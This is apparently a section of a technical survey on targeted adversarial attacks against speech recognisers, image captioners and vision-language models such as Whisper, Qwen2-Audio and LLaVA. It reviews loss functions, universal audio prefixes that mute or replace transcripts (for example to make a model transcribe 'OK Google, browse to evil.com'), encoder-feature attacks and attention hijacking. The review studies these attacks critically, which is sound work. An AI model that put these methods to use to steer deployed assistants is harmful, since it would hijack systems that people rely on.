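Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise both losses from the start, so they first looked for a small perturbation that produced the target, gradually lowering the limit on its peak as Carlini and Wagner did. They then removed the limit and added the masking penalty with a small weight. Every 20 steps, they raised the weight if the attack still worked, and every 50 steps they lowered it if the attack failed.

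Qin and colleagues altered 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, and gave each the transcript of another recording of similar length as its target. The speech-to-text system Lingvo produced the exact target for all 1,000, though it had transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error. The similar lengths made the task easier, and Qin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to turn ten words into twenty.

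They also asked 80 people to listen to 100 of the clips, alongside attacks made for the same targets with Carlini and Wagner's method. Those attacks had succeeded every time too. The analysis excluded three people who failed control questions.

| | Unaltered | With masking | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners heard noise in the clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Listeners judged it identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

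When listeners had to pick the more natural of two clips, they chose the original over the masked attack 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the perturbation is hard to notice in a single clip, but listeners can sometimes detect it when they compare the two directly.

Both kinds of attack also failed when Qin and colleagues simulated the echo of a room, with the success rate falling from 100% to 0%. Attacks trained on 1,000 simulated rooms worked 63% to 65% of the time in new simulated rooms, but every listener heard noise in the audio. The researchers could add the masking penalty to 81% of these examples. This lowered the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise.

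### Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper, a family of transformer speech recognisers, on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, and it copes well with ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it also withstands white-box attacks. They used the log-probability loss with a penalty on the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation and a limit on its peak amplitude. After each successful attack they cut that limit by 30%, up to eight times.

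The plain version of this attack had trouble with Whisper because the first token was hard to change, so Olivier and Raj doubled that token's weight in the loss. The toy captioner suggests why this helps. With the target "cat sits", "sits" already scores highest once the decoder receives "cat", so the attack mostly has to replace the first word. Whisper was trained on a lot of text, so it may also rely heavily on the earlier words of a sentence to predict the later ones.

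They perturbed 17 LibriSpeech recordings to try to make the model transcribe each one as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and used a beam width of 5. They measured distortion by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the recording's total energy with the perturbation's, so a higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. This ratio isn't comparable with decibel figures based on peaks. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

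| Model size | English-only: exact | English-only: mean ratio | Multilingual: exact | Multilingual: mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Large | none released | | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

Targeted attacks succeeded all 17 times, at 37 dB, against a transformer recogniser similar in size to Whisper small but trained only on LibriSpeech. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper resists targeted attacks slightly better than this model but remains vulnerable, and that multilingual training may help.

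The evidence suggests that multilingual models are harder to attack than English-only ones. Over the four sizes that exist in both versions, the attack succeeded in 60 of 68 attempts on the English-only models and 47 of 68 on the multilingual ones. At every size, the successful perturbations were also 4 to 11 dB louder on the multilingual model. But all the attacks used the same 17 recordings and the same English target sentence. Each attack also ran for at most 2,000 steps, so some may have failed because the search didn't find a perturbation that would have worked.

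The effect of model size is harder to judge, because the attacks on the two smallest sizes used a weaker distortion penalty than the others. Olivier and Raj also state that they count an attack as successful only if its ratio is above 30 dB, but the average ratios for the multilingual medium and large models are below that. Under that rule, these two models would have fewer successes than the table shows.

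### Exact transcripts from current models

Audio-language models, which connect a speech encoder to a large language model, can also be made to produce an exact target output. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Qwen2-Audio, which combines the Whisper large-v3 encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The attack minimises the target output's perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is lowest where the log-probability loss is lowest.

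Sadasivan and colleagues built noises to make the model output "Hey Qwen" or one of two short commands that begin with it. The noises lasted two or four seconds and peaked at 1% or 10% of the maximum amplitude. For each of the twelve combinations of target, length and peak, they sampled ten outputs at random, and all 120 matched the target exactly. This suggests that the model assigned most of the probability to the target, since random sampling can pick any likely output.

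The noise in these experiments was the model's entire input, with no recording or text prompt, so the attack had no other words to suppress. The results therefore don't show how easily someone's speech can be altered. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes a single perturbation, made without access to the language model, that steers Qwen2-Audio toward chosen outputs across different recordings and speakers.

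For Whisper, the most recent figures come from Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*. They leave the speech unchanged and put a sound of about one second in front of it. The same sound has to work for any recording, so they minimise the average loss over many utterances:

$$\min_{\hat x}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{loss}(\hat x \oplus x,\, t)\right]$$

Here $\hat x$ is the prefix and $\oplus$ joins two sounds end to end. For Whisper, they also gave the opening token extra weight, following Olivier and Raj, and used the same target sentence. They trained each prefix on one part of LibriSpeech and tested it on another.

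| Recogniser | Exact transcripts |
|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 95.3% |
| Whisper base | 98.7% |
| Whisper small | 99.6% |
| Whisper medium | 98.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 83.9% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 96.0% |
| Omnilingual ASR with a transformer decoder, 300 million parameters | 91.5% |
| Omnilingual ASR with a transformer decoder, 1 billion parameters | 91.8% |

These figures average 94.4%, not the stated 93.4%. Each rate also depends on one prefix and one sentence, so the lower result for large-v3 could reflect one poor training run.

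A one-second audio prefix can replace the transcript of a whole utterance because the decoder ends a transcript by writing a special token. If the prefix makes the decoder write the target and then that token, the speech that follows is not transcribed. A CTC recogniser has no such token and continues to produce characters from later frames. Liu, Innuganti and Yan tested five CTC models only with prefixes that add a phrase before the normal transcript, so they report no complete-transcript results for these models.

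Prefixes trained for playback also worked when played through a loudspeaker 10 cm from the recording laptop. For three short target sentences, the success rates in an office and a flat were 85% to 90% on Whisper base and 92% to 97% on the smaller Omnilingual model.

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) applies the same strict measure to current CTC models when the sound is played through a portable speaker. A heavier penalty on audible noise unexpectedly made the attack more effective, but it also required many more steps, which may explain the improvement.

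None of these newer studies measures how small a change to a recording of someone speaking can be and still make Whisper large-v3 or Qwen2-Audio write an arbitrary sentence. The earlier studies of DeepSpeech and Lingvo each used about 1,000 pairs of recordings and targets. The newer ones used only one to three fixed target sentences, and they played the noise alone or before the speech. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) leaves the upper limit of white-box attacks on Whisper to future work.

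The choice of loss is also untested. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes the margin loss for classifiers as undefined for transcripts of variable length and uses the recogniser's ordinary sequence loss instead. A margin between whole transcripts would require searching for the strongest rival transcript, but an attacker who feeds in the target's tokens can compute Chen and colleagues' hinge term for each one, in Whisper as in a captioner. Olivier and Raj, Sadasivan and colleagues, and Liu, Innuganti and Yan all used losses based on log probabilities, so their experiments don't show whether a hinge loss would reduce the distortion on these models.

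## Can an attack on speech change only part of a transcript?

Researchers who study speech attacks use "partial" for three aims: changing a few words while keeping the others, cutting a transcript short or emptying it, and accepting a transcript that is close to the target. All three differ from partial targets for captions, where the attacker specifies some words and the model generates the rest.

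### Changing one word and keeping the sentence

Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, tested small edits on an English and a German version of DeepSpeech. In one experiment they inserted a single negation into a phrase, so that a voice assistant would not act on a command. In another they changed one vowel or consonant to make a different word, such as "can" to "con", or the German "Frau" (woman) to "frei" (free). They also tried unrelated sentences of similar length, targets half as long as the original, and targets 50% longer. They used Carlini and Wagner's CTC attack, followed by Qin and colleagues' masking step.

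All the negations succeeded in both languages, with and without masking, as did the unrelated sentences and the shortened targets. Only the longer targets sometimes failed, at most two out of 40. With success rates this high, the experiments can't show whether a one-word edit is easier than a new sentence. The statistical tests compare the two languages, not the types of edit. Attacks on the German model usually took fewer steps, but that model was also less accurate, with a word error rate of 15.1% against 8.3%. Markert and colleagues made only seven examples per language for each type of sound change, too few for a statistical test.

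A negated command is still a complete target, even though it changes only part of the original transcript. The same is true of a caption target that changes a single word.

The CTC loss is computed over the complete target, even when only part of the transcript has to change. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a recogniser that outputs "ABCX" when the target is "ABCD". Only the last letter has to change, but minimising the loss also makes the "A" more like an "A". Suppose there are four frames, one per letter, and the target letter's probability is 0.8 in each of the first three frames and 0.3 in the last. The gradient pushes each target letter's logit up by one minus its probability. The pushes on A, B and C total 0.6 and the push on D is 0.7, so almost half of the total goes to letters that are already correct. In a 30-letter target with one wrong letter and the same probabilities,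 the share would be nearly nine tenths.

Markert and colleagues note this effect in their experiments and call it unavoidable with the CTC loss. The hinge loss on a fixed alignment avoids it and would suit small edits well, because the attacker could take most of the alignment from the original recording and would only have to choose frames for the new letters.

### Making the recogniser write nothing

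Carlini and Wagner found silence easier to reach than a chosen phrase. A perturbation below −45 dB, with a peak less than about 1/180 of the recording's, was enough to empty any transcript. Their best attack on chosen phrases averaged −38 dB. With $y^i_k$ for the probability of symbol $k$ in frame $i$, the loss for silence is

$$\sum_i \max\left\{\max_{k \notin \{\text{blank, space}\}} y^i_k \;-\; \max_{k \in \{\text{blank, space}\}} y^i_k,\; 0\right\}$$

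(The printed formula has its signs reversed, as does the paper's hinge loss for phrases.) Every frame must be read as blank, so the attacker doesn't need to choose an alignment. Frames that the recogniser already reads as blank add nothing to the loss. The attack also only has to remove sounds, whereas a new phrase may need sounds that the recording lacks.

An attack can silence Whisper by targeting only the special token that ends its transcripts. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a 0.64-second sound that makes this token the first one the decoder outputs. As in *GhostPrefix*, the same sound has to work in front of any recording, so they maximised the end token's probability over a whole training set. They limited the sound's amplitude to 2% of full scale. They trained one prefix for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested it on LibriSpeech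 recordings not used in its training. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the multilingual medium model, the failures averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the successes. The attack still shortened the failures' transcripts to an average of 25 words. Almost all the errors in these transcripts were missing words, so the attack had partly suppressed the output, although it was not designed for partial suppression.

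Larger models need a longer prefix. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, applied the method to Qwen2-Audio and to Granite-Speech, a similar model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the share of empty transcripts:

| Prefix length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
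|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Ma, Qian and colleagues attribute the gap on Granite-Speech to its default beam search settings, which favour longer outputs. An empty transcript is the shortest possible output, so these settings favour it least.

They also trained prefixes to mute Qwen2-Audio for some speakers only. One muted 92% of recordings of women but also 15% of those of men. Another muted 71% of recordings of men and almost none of women. A prefix meant to mute Chinese and keep English emptied 93% of the Chinese transcripts and none of the English ones, although the word error rate on English rose from 5.6% to 14.9%. These prefixes target only some recordings, but they are designed to remove the whole transcript of each one.

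### Is partial suppression easier than silence?

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, deliberately aimed to cut transcripts short. They reasoned that an attack that lets a few words through could be quieter than one that has to remove everything. Their objective for the prefix $a$ averages the log probability of the end token over the first $T$ positions of each transcript:

$$\max_{a}\; \sum_{i} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x_i,\, y_{<t})$$

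They describe this as a relaxation, but an average of logarithms is high only if the end token is probable at all $T$ positions. For example, when $T = 2$ and the end token has a probability of 0.9 at the first position and 0.01 at the second, the transcript is almost certainly empty, yet the average is −2.36. A probability of 0.3 at both positions gives a better score, −1.20, even though greedy decoding might then pick another token each time. A real relaxation would only require the end token to be the most probable token at one of the positions, as Chen and colleagues' keyword loss does for keywords.

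The results on Whisper tiny.en, the smallest English-only model, don't show a clear advantage either. The prefix lasted 0.64 seconds. Without an attack, the average transcript length was about 122, apparently in characters.

| Peak limit (share of full scale) | Complete suppression: empty | Mean length | Partial suppression: empty | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 4% | 107 | 9% | 110 |
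| 0.25% | 74% | 32 | 43% | 71 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0 | 96% | 3 |

Wong and Shen base their case for partial suppression on the word error rate, which reached 97% at the lowest of these limits. They give no word error rate for complete suppression at that limit, so the comparison is incomplete. The 97% is also hard to reconcile with their other measures. The transcripts were only about a tenth shorter than normal, and their BLEU score against the correct text fell only from 0.65 to 0.56. A few short recordings whose transcripts contained many invented words could explain the difference, because they can sharply raise an average error rate.

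With shorter prefixes, the partial objective sometimes did better. At a peak limit of 0.5% and a length of 0.3 seconds, it emptied 88% of transcripts, compared with 38% for the complete objective. But at 0.2 seconds it did worse, emptying 6% compared with 22%. Most of the results come from a single training run tested on 250 clips, and the partial attack did not converge on the larger small.en model. The evidence is stronger that complete suppression still works on both models at a quarter of the loudness that Raina and colleagues allowed.

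Even a well-designed attack that forces an early end token could remove only the end of a transcript, because everything after the token disappears. To delete a word from the middle, the attacker needs a complete target transcript that leaves the word out.

### Accepting a transcript that is close to the target

Ma, Petridis and Pantic tested "partially targeted" attacks, which may get up to half the words wrong, on recognisers that use both sound and lip movements. They altered the audio and the video together. The recordings came from GRID, a collection of six-word commands such as "place blue at p one again", so up to three words could be wrong. They made 300 altered recordings for each of ten target commands.

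| Audio limit (of 32,768) | Video limit (of 255) | Success, up to 50% wrong | Success, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 100% | 77% |
| 512 | 8 | 94% | 36% |
| 256 | 8 | 67% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 99% | 66% |
| 512 | 4 | 78% | 19% |
| 256 | 4 | 42% | 2% |

The definition of success matters more when the noise limits are stricter. The looser definition also allowed quieter noise. At the most generous limits, the added sound was at −43 dB for partially targeted attacks and −35 dB for exact ones.

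Some of the partial successes would occur without any attack. GRID has four commands, four colours, four prepositions, 25 letters, ten digits and four adverbs. If speakers chose each word at random, two sentences would agree on at least three of the six words about 8% of the time. This accounts for little of the 94%, but it is four times the lowest success rate for exact targets.

The looser definition of success doesn't work for small edits, because the unaltered transcript can already meet it. If the recording says "unlock the front door" and the target is "do not unlock the front door", the unaltered transcript lacks only two of the target's six words. That is an error rate of 33%, which counts as a success. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) describes a more informative approach, which measures the output's word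 error rate separately against the target and against what the speaker said.

Ma, Petridis and Pantic also built a detector for these attacks. It uses a network to score how well lip movements match the sound, assuming that adversarial noise weakens the match. Given one altered and one unaltered recording, the detector would rank the altered one as more suspicious 74% to 84% of the time for partially targeted attacks, and 83% to 90% for exact ones. Attacks with looser targets are therefore easier to carry out and harder to detect, probably because they need less noise. None of the attacks was designed to preserve the match between lips and sound, so these figures may not hold against an attacker who knows about the detector.

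### Altering only a few seconds of sound

An attacker can also perturb only part of the recording. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes a test that alters a single phoneme, about 31 milliseconds of sound, and checks how the recogniser transcribes the rest of the sentence. The test is necessary because a local error can spread to later words if the recogniser uses earlier words to predict them.

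The attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* alters a three-second window of live speech. A language model predicts the next words from the first one to four seconds, and a generator uses the audio and the text to produce noise for the window. The noise has a hundredth of the energy of the speech it covers. In the best setting, the attack raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser, from 2% to 35.6%. The same generator raised it to 15.2% without any text.

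This attack alters only three seconds of the audio, but it can change words anywhere in the transcript. It is untargeted and its loss covers the whole transcript, so no part of the loss preserves the words spoken outside that window. An attack meant to change only the words spoken in those three seconds would need a second loss term to keep the others unchanged.

The same noise had almost no effect on Whisper small. Across 12 combinations of listening time and delay, and four versions of the attack, Whisper's word error rate was between 4.1% and 5.3%, compared with about 4% for unaltered speech. In all 48 cases, the median error rate within the altered window was zero. For HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, the median within the window was between 12.5% and 55.6%. *Hearing the Unspoken* offers several possible reasons, including that Whisper's encoder receives the clean speech on both sides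 of the window and its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged passage.

These reasons are plausible but untested. The null result doesn't show that Whisper resists short perturbations, because the noise came from generators trained only against CTC recognisers. Raina and colleagues trained 0.64 seconds of sound on the same model and left 98.7% of its transcripts empty.

### Could free words work for speech?

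A limited literature search found no speech attack that uses GEM, the latent SVM or any other objective that leaves some words unspecified. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* lists only two aims for an attack, to cause any wrong transcript or to produce a chosen sentence.

Speech would add the problem of timing. In a caption, the fourth word is the decoder's fourth step. In a recording, the fourth word can start at many different frames, depending on how long the free words before it last. For a CTC recogniser, the marginal likelihood therefore has two sums, one over the free words and one over the alignments of each resulting sentence:

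$$P(\text{fixed words} \mid x) = \sum_{\text{free words}} \;\sum_{\pi \in \Pi(\text{sentence})} \;\prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

This sum is easier to compute than the one for captions, although it looks harder, because a program can keep running totals from frame to frame, as it does for the CTC loss. To track a free word, it only has to record whether the word has started and which symbol came last, which takes about 30 totals per free word. The exact sum would make GEM's estimate unnecessary. As with captions, a high marginal likelihood would still not guarantee success. Keeping the totals also takes much more computation if decoding uses a language model, as DeepSpeech's does, because each word's score then depends on the words before it.

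The latent SVM would instead select one filling and one alignment. The start time of a fixed word would be a hidden variable, much like the unknown position of the DNA pattern in Yu and Joachims' experiment. For Whisper, the attacker could use GEM almost unchanged, but Whisper outputs pieces of words, so a free word may span one or more tokens.

Attackers may have little need for partial targets in speech. Unlike a photograph, which fits many captions, a recording of speech usually has one correct transcript, so an attacker can fill the gaps in a partial target with the original words. That makes the target complete, and Carlini and Wagner reached every complete target they tried. Leaving some words unspecified could still reduce the distortion, though probably not by much. Each extra character in a target added about 0.1 dB of distortion in Carlini and Wagner's attack, so if that figure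 carries over, leaving ten characters unspecified would reduce the distortion by about 1 dB.

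## How far do the results hold for other models and for defended ones?

Most of the success rates so far come from tests that favour the attacker, who built each perturbation on the same model that later received it and delivered the altered image or recording unchanged. An attack is more worrying if it also works on models the attacker has never seen, and less worrying if noise, compression or special training stops it.

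### From one captioner to another

Chen and colleagues altered images to fool Show and Tell, then tested the same images on Show-Attend-and-Tell. They used scores such as BLEU to measure how much the new captions overlapped with the targets, because an exact match would have been the wrong test.

Even if an attack transfers perfectly, the second captioner will describe the target scene in its own words. If the target is "A brown dog runs on the beach" and the second captioner outputs "A dog running along the shore", an exact-match test counts the transfer as a failure. The two captioners' descriptions overlap only partly even on unaltered photographs, so we can hardly expect a transferred caption to match its target more closely.

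The transferred captions came close to this ceiling, but only at high distortion. At that level, the content of a target can therefore transfer from one captioner to another even when its exact wording does not.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports a more recent transfer test on four versions of the vision-language model LLaVA, which share a language model but have different image encoders. One uses the original CLIP encoder, which learned to match images with text. Another uses FARE, a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned to resist attacks while keeping its features close to those of the original. The other two use AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which learned from altered images throughout their training, first on a very large collection of images with text and then on ImageNet.

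The attacks were untargeted and could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of MSCOCO photographs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human ones, with more weight on rarer words. A lower score means a worse caption.

| Encoder used to build the images | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-H | Tested on AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
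| None (unaltered images) | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Sharing a language model hardly helped the attacks transfer. Images built on CLIP ruined the CLIP version's captions but barely affected the other three versions. Images built on FARE, however, seriously damaged the CLIP version's captions. One plausible reason is that an attack on FARE has to change features that are hard to change, and that CLIP, the model FARE came from, uses the same features.

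Images built on one of the two AdvXL encoders lowered the other's score by about 14%, compared with almost 60% when the encoder was the same. These figures don't support the study's description of the transfer as strong. The results also measure only damage, since a low CIDEr score shows that the caption no longer fits the photograph, but not whether it resembles one the attacker wanted.

### Attacks that use only the image encoder

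If the encoder matters this much, an attacker may not need the decoder at all. Write $\phi(I)$ for the features that the encoder computes from an image. The attacker picks a second photograph $I'$ and looks for a perturbation that makes the features of the two images agree:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\phi(I+\delta) - \phi(I')\|_2^2$$

The decoder receives the image only through these features. If the two images' features matched exactly, any decoder attached to this encoder would produce the same caption for both. In practice they match only approximately, so the captions may differ.

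Aafaq and colleagues used this loss on Show and Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell. A second network, the generator, produces the perturbation from a fixed random pattern instead of a photograph, so the generator appears to learn a single perturbation for all the photographs of one class. The table gives success rates at the smallest and largest limits on the perturbation. METEOR, another overlap score, also accepts synonyms.

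| Test of success | Show and Tell, smallest | Show and Tell, largest | Show-Attend-and-Tell, smallest | Show-Attend-and-Tell, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 31.9% | 64.1% | 39.3% | 66.7% |
| METEOR above 0.25 | 50.4% | 73.5% | 58.6% | 81.5% |
| METEOR above 0.15 | 71.3% | 90.1% | 74.6% | 95.3% |

The number of exact matches is impressive for an attack that doesn't use the decoder. At the largest limit, exact matches are almost twice as common as successes in Chen and colleagues' attacks on the classifier's label, even though those attacks were judged by a much looser test.

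Aafaq and colleagues also consider exact match too strict, but their lowest threshold, 0.15, is too lenient. For the target "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground", it accepts the caption "a dog that is laying down on ground", which mentions neither the bottle nor the colours. Some captions of unrelated scenes probably pass too. On two simple captioners that they trained themselves, captions of unaltered photographs had METEOR scores of about 0.22 and 0.21 against human captions, while captions of heavily altered photographs still scored about 0.11 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.15 is therefore about halfway between the scores of correct and wrong descriptions. These averages are only a rough guide, because they compare captions with human ones instead of with a target.

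The same experiment shows how much the choice of score matters. On one of the simple captioners, the strongest attack lowered BLEU-1 from 65.3 to 42.9, but CIDEr fell by 87%, from 77.0 to 10.1. The fall in BLEU-1 was more likely small because words such as "a", "on" and "with" occur in almost every caption, and CIDEr gives these words little weight. Aafaq and colleagues instead read it as a sign that most words in the captions stay the same.

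When Xu and colleagues sent gradients through the decoder, GEM produced more than 99% of complete target captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell but only 44.0% on Show and Tell. Aafaq and colleagues' encoder attack had almost the same success rate on both models. Both groups attribute GEM's low rate to the path that gradients take through Show and Tell's decoder, which the encoder attack avoids. The encoder attack's results are further evidence that the rate was low because the search was difficult, not because Show and Tell is robust.

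### The same idea on vision-language models

Zini and colleagues matched encoder features on four current vision-language models. They paired 1,000 photographs at random, so an attack might have to turn a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp. The search took 50 gradient steps. These are the success rates, judged by meaning, with pixels running from 0 to 1:

| Largest change to a pixel | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
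|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.2% | 41.2% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 20.9% | 47.1% | 27.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 | 25.0% | 45.9% | 29.5% | 1.6% |

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but the flat rates are at least as much evidence of a weak search as of a strong model. A change of 0.20 is a fifth of the range from black to white, which should give an attacker a lot of freedom, but 50 steps may have been too few to use it. If each step were 0.001, for example, the attack could move a pixel by at most 0.05. The published description doesn't give the step size. Untargeted attacks changed Phi-3.5-Vision's description at least 93% of the time, so its features are easy to move, though perhaps not toward a chosen photograph.

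The method's main advantage is that it needs little computation. It computes gradients only through the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these models. On Qwen2.5-VL, it took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Wang and colleagues' whole-model attack usually succeeded on a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, so this failure doesn't show that whole-model attacks are impractical.

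Zini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could build an image on one open model and use it against any system with the same encoder. They state that the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen share an encoder. It is reasonable to expect the attack to transfer, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Which targets can an encoder attack reach?

An encoder attack controls what the picture appears to show, but the decoder determines the wording, so whether the attack is enough depends on the type of target.

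This approach suits a target defined by meaning, because the caption only has to describe the right scene, and a keyword that names the main object. For a complete sentence, the attacker needs a photograph that the model already describes in exactly those words, and finding one requires access to the decoder or at least to its captions. Such photographs exist for the complete targets used by Chen and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, because those targets came from the captioner's own descriptions of other photographs.

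Matching image features works less well when the target fixes words at particular positions, because two decoders may describe the same features as "a man is holding a kite" and "a kite in the hands of a man". Matching the features therefore does not control which word appears at a given position. If the target describes no scene, such as a refusal or a list of unrelated words, there may be no suitable photograph to match, and the attacker then has to compute gradients through the decoder.

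### One perturbation for many images

An attacker who can't see the victim's photograph in advance needs a perturbation that works on any image. *CaptionFool* presents such an attack on BLIP, a captioner with a transformer encoder and decoder. BLIP divides a 384-by-384-pixel image into 576 square patches and adds one extra token, for the paper's total of 577 units. The attack replaces the content of only a few patches.

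The search works as follows:

1. It gives BLIP a batch of photographs and finds the patches that receive the most attention in each.
2. It selects the patches that appear most often across the batch, so that every image will have the same patches altered.
3. It adjusts the content of these patches to raise the probability of "a picture of a" followed by the target word, with a second term that draws attention to them.

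With seven altered patches, about 1.2% of the image, the attack succeeded on average 94% to 96% of the time, depending on the group of target words. The test used 50 photographs from MSCOCO, a different collection from the one used to search for the perturbation. The perturbation therefore carries over to new images, but every result comes from the model the attacker optimised against.

The paper calls these outputs "arbitrary target captions" but doesn't define success. Its examples suggest that the caption only had to contain the target word. For the target "balloon", whose full sentence would be "a picture of a balloon", BLIP wrote "a balloon with a heart on it". The rates are therefore much more comparable with those for keywords than with those for complete captions.

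The paper also states that the harmless target words were missing from the MSCOCO training captions. This is hard to believe for "cake" and "bottle", because both are MSCOCO object categories and Show and Tell, trained on the same collection, can output "cake". Some test photographs could contain these objects, so counting how often the words appear in captions generated without an attack would make the figures easier to interpret.

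The seven patches are also visible. Patch-Fool, the classifier attack this one builds on, puts no limit on how much each pixel in a patch may change. A version that spread the changes over single pixels had to alter a much larger area, 27% of the pixels, to get "balloon" into 98% of captions and "cake" into 96%.

### One response for many questions

An attacker may not know which question a user will ask a vision-language model about an image. Wang and colleagues built each altered image using one question, then tested it with that question, five rewordings and five unrelated questions. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255 (about 0.063) on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack counted as a success only if the model's reply matched the attacker's target exactly.

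The table compares Attention Hijacking, the attack by Wang and colleagues, with two ordinary attacks, which minimise only the log-probability loss for the target reply. One of these two takes plain gradient steps and the other uses the Adam optimiser. Each cell gives the success rates for the same question, reworded questions and unrelated questions.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
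|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, plain steps | 69%, 52%, 24% | 93%, 34%, 4% | 27%, 12%, 2% |
| Log-probability, Adam | 99%, 51%, 9% | 94%, 4%, 0.1% | 86%, 15%, 0.3% |
| Attention Hijacking | 98%, 86%, 67% | 98%, 97%, 96% | 88%, 79%, 66% |

Adam made the attack stronger on the original question for all three models, but weaker on unrelated questions. The search apparently found perturbations that depended on the exact wording of the question. A success rate for a single question can therefore greatly overstate how well an attack works in practice.

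Wang and colleagues looked at where the language model directs its attention while it writes the reply. When an attack carried over to a new question, the words of the reply still drew mainly on the image. When the attack failed, they drew more on the question. Their method adds a loss that keeps attention on the image. For one attention head, let $\bar A_{\text{img}}$ be the average attention that a reply token pays to an image token and $\bar A_{\text{txt}}$ the average it pays to a token of the question. The penalty is

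$$\max\left\{0,\; r - \frac{\bar A_{\text{img}}}{\bar A_{\text{txt}} + \tau}\right\}^2$$

where $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and $r$ is 1.5. This is another hinge loss. If image tokens receive half as much attention on average as question tokens, the shortfall is about 1 and so is the penalty. Once they receive one and a half times as much, the penalty is zero and the search can concentrate on the words of the reply. Wang and colleagues apply it to a random 40% of the attention heads.

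A test on InternVL-2.5 with one target reply supports their explanation. With the full method, 99.6% of attacks worked on unrelated questions. Without the attention penalty, 14.0% did, although every attack still worked on the original question. The rate fell less when the method did not train on extra questions (96.0%) or did not gradually shorten its steps (74.7%).

An attack on encoder features doesn't have this problem, because the question doesn't affect the features in models of this type. But the model would then answer each question as if it had been shown the target photograph, so its replies would differ. Only an attack through the language model can force the same reply to every question.

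### Raised error rates and reached targets in speech

In speech, it is easy to mistake a garbled transcript for a successful targeted attack. Suppose someone says "turn on the light", the attacker wants "open the door", and a second recogniser writes "don the lied". The word error rate is 75% against the spoken words, which looks like a successful transfer. But it is still 67% against the target, and the only target word in the transcript is "the", which the speaker said anyway.

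The untargeted noise in *Hearing the Unspoken* raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0 but left Whisper almost unaffected. Olivier and colleagues measured how closely the output matched a target when they transferred perturbations between models. In one comparison, the perturbations produced less than half of the target's characters, which is far from a usable sentence.

Ziv and colleagues steered Qwen2-Audio toward chosen outputs without access to its language model, which is the closest speech counterpart to the encoder attacks on images. The distinction between meaning and wording matters more for speech than for images, because a recogniser is supposed to write down particular words. A transcript that only roughly matches the target's meaning is usually a failed attack.

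### Noise and compression

Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings are fragile. Slight random noise, or saving the file as an MP3, is enough to destroy the target transcript. An attacker who expects noise can prepare for it by lowering the average loss over many random noises $\eta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\text{CTC-loss}(x+\delta+\eta,\, t)\right]$$

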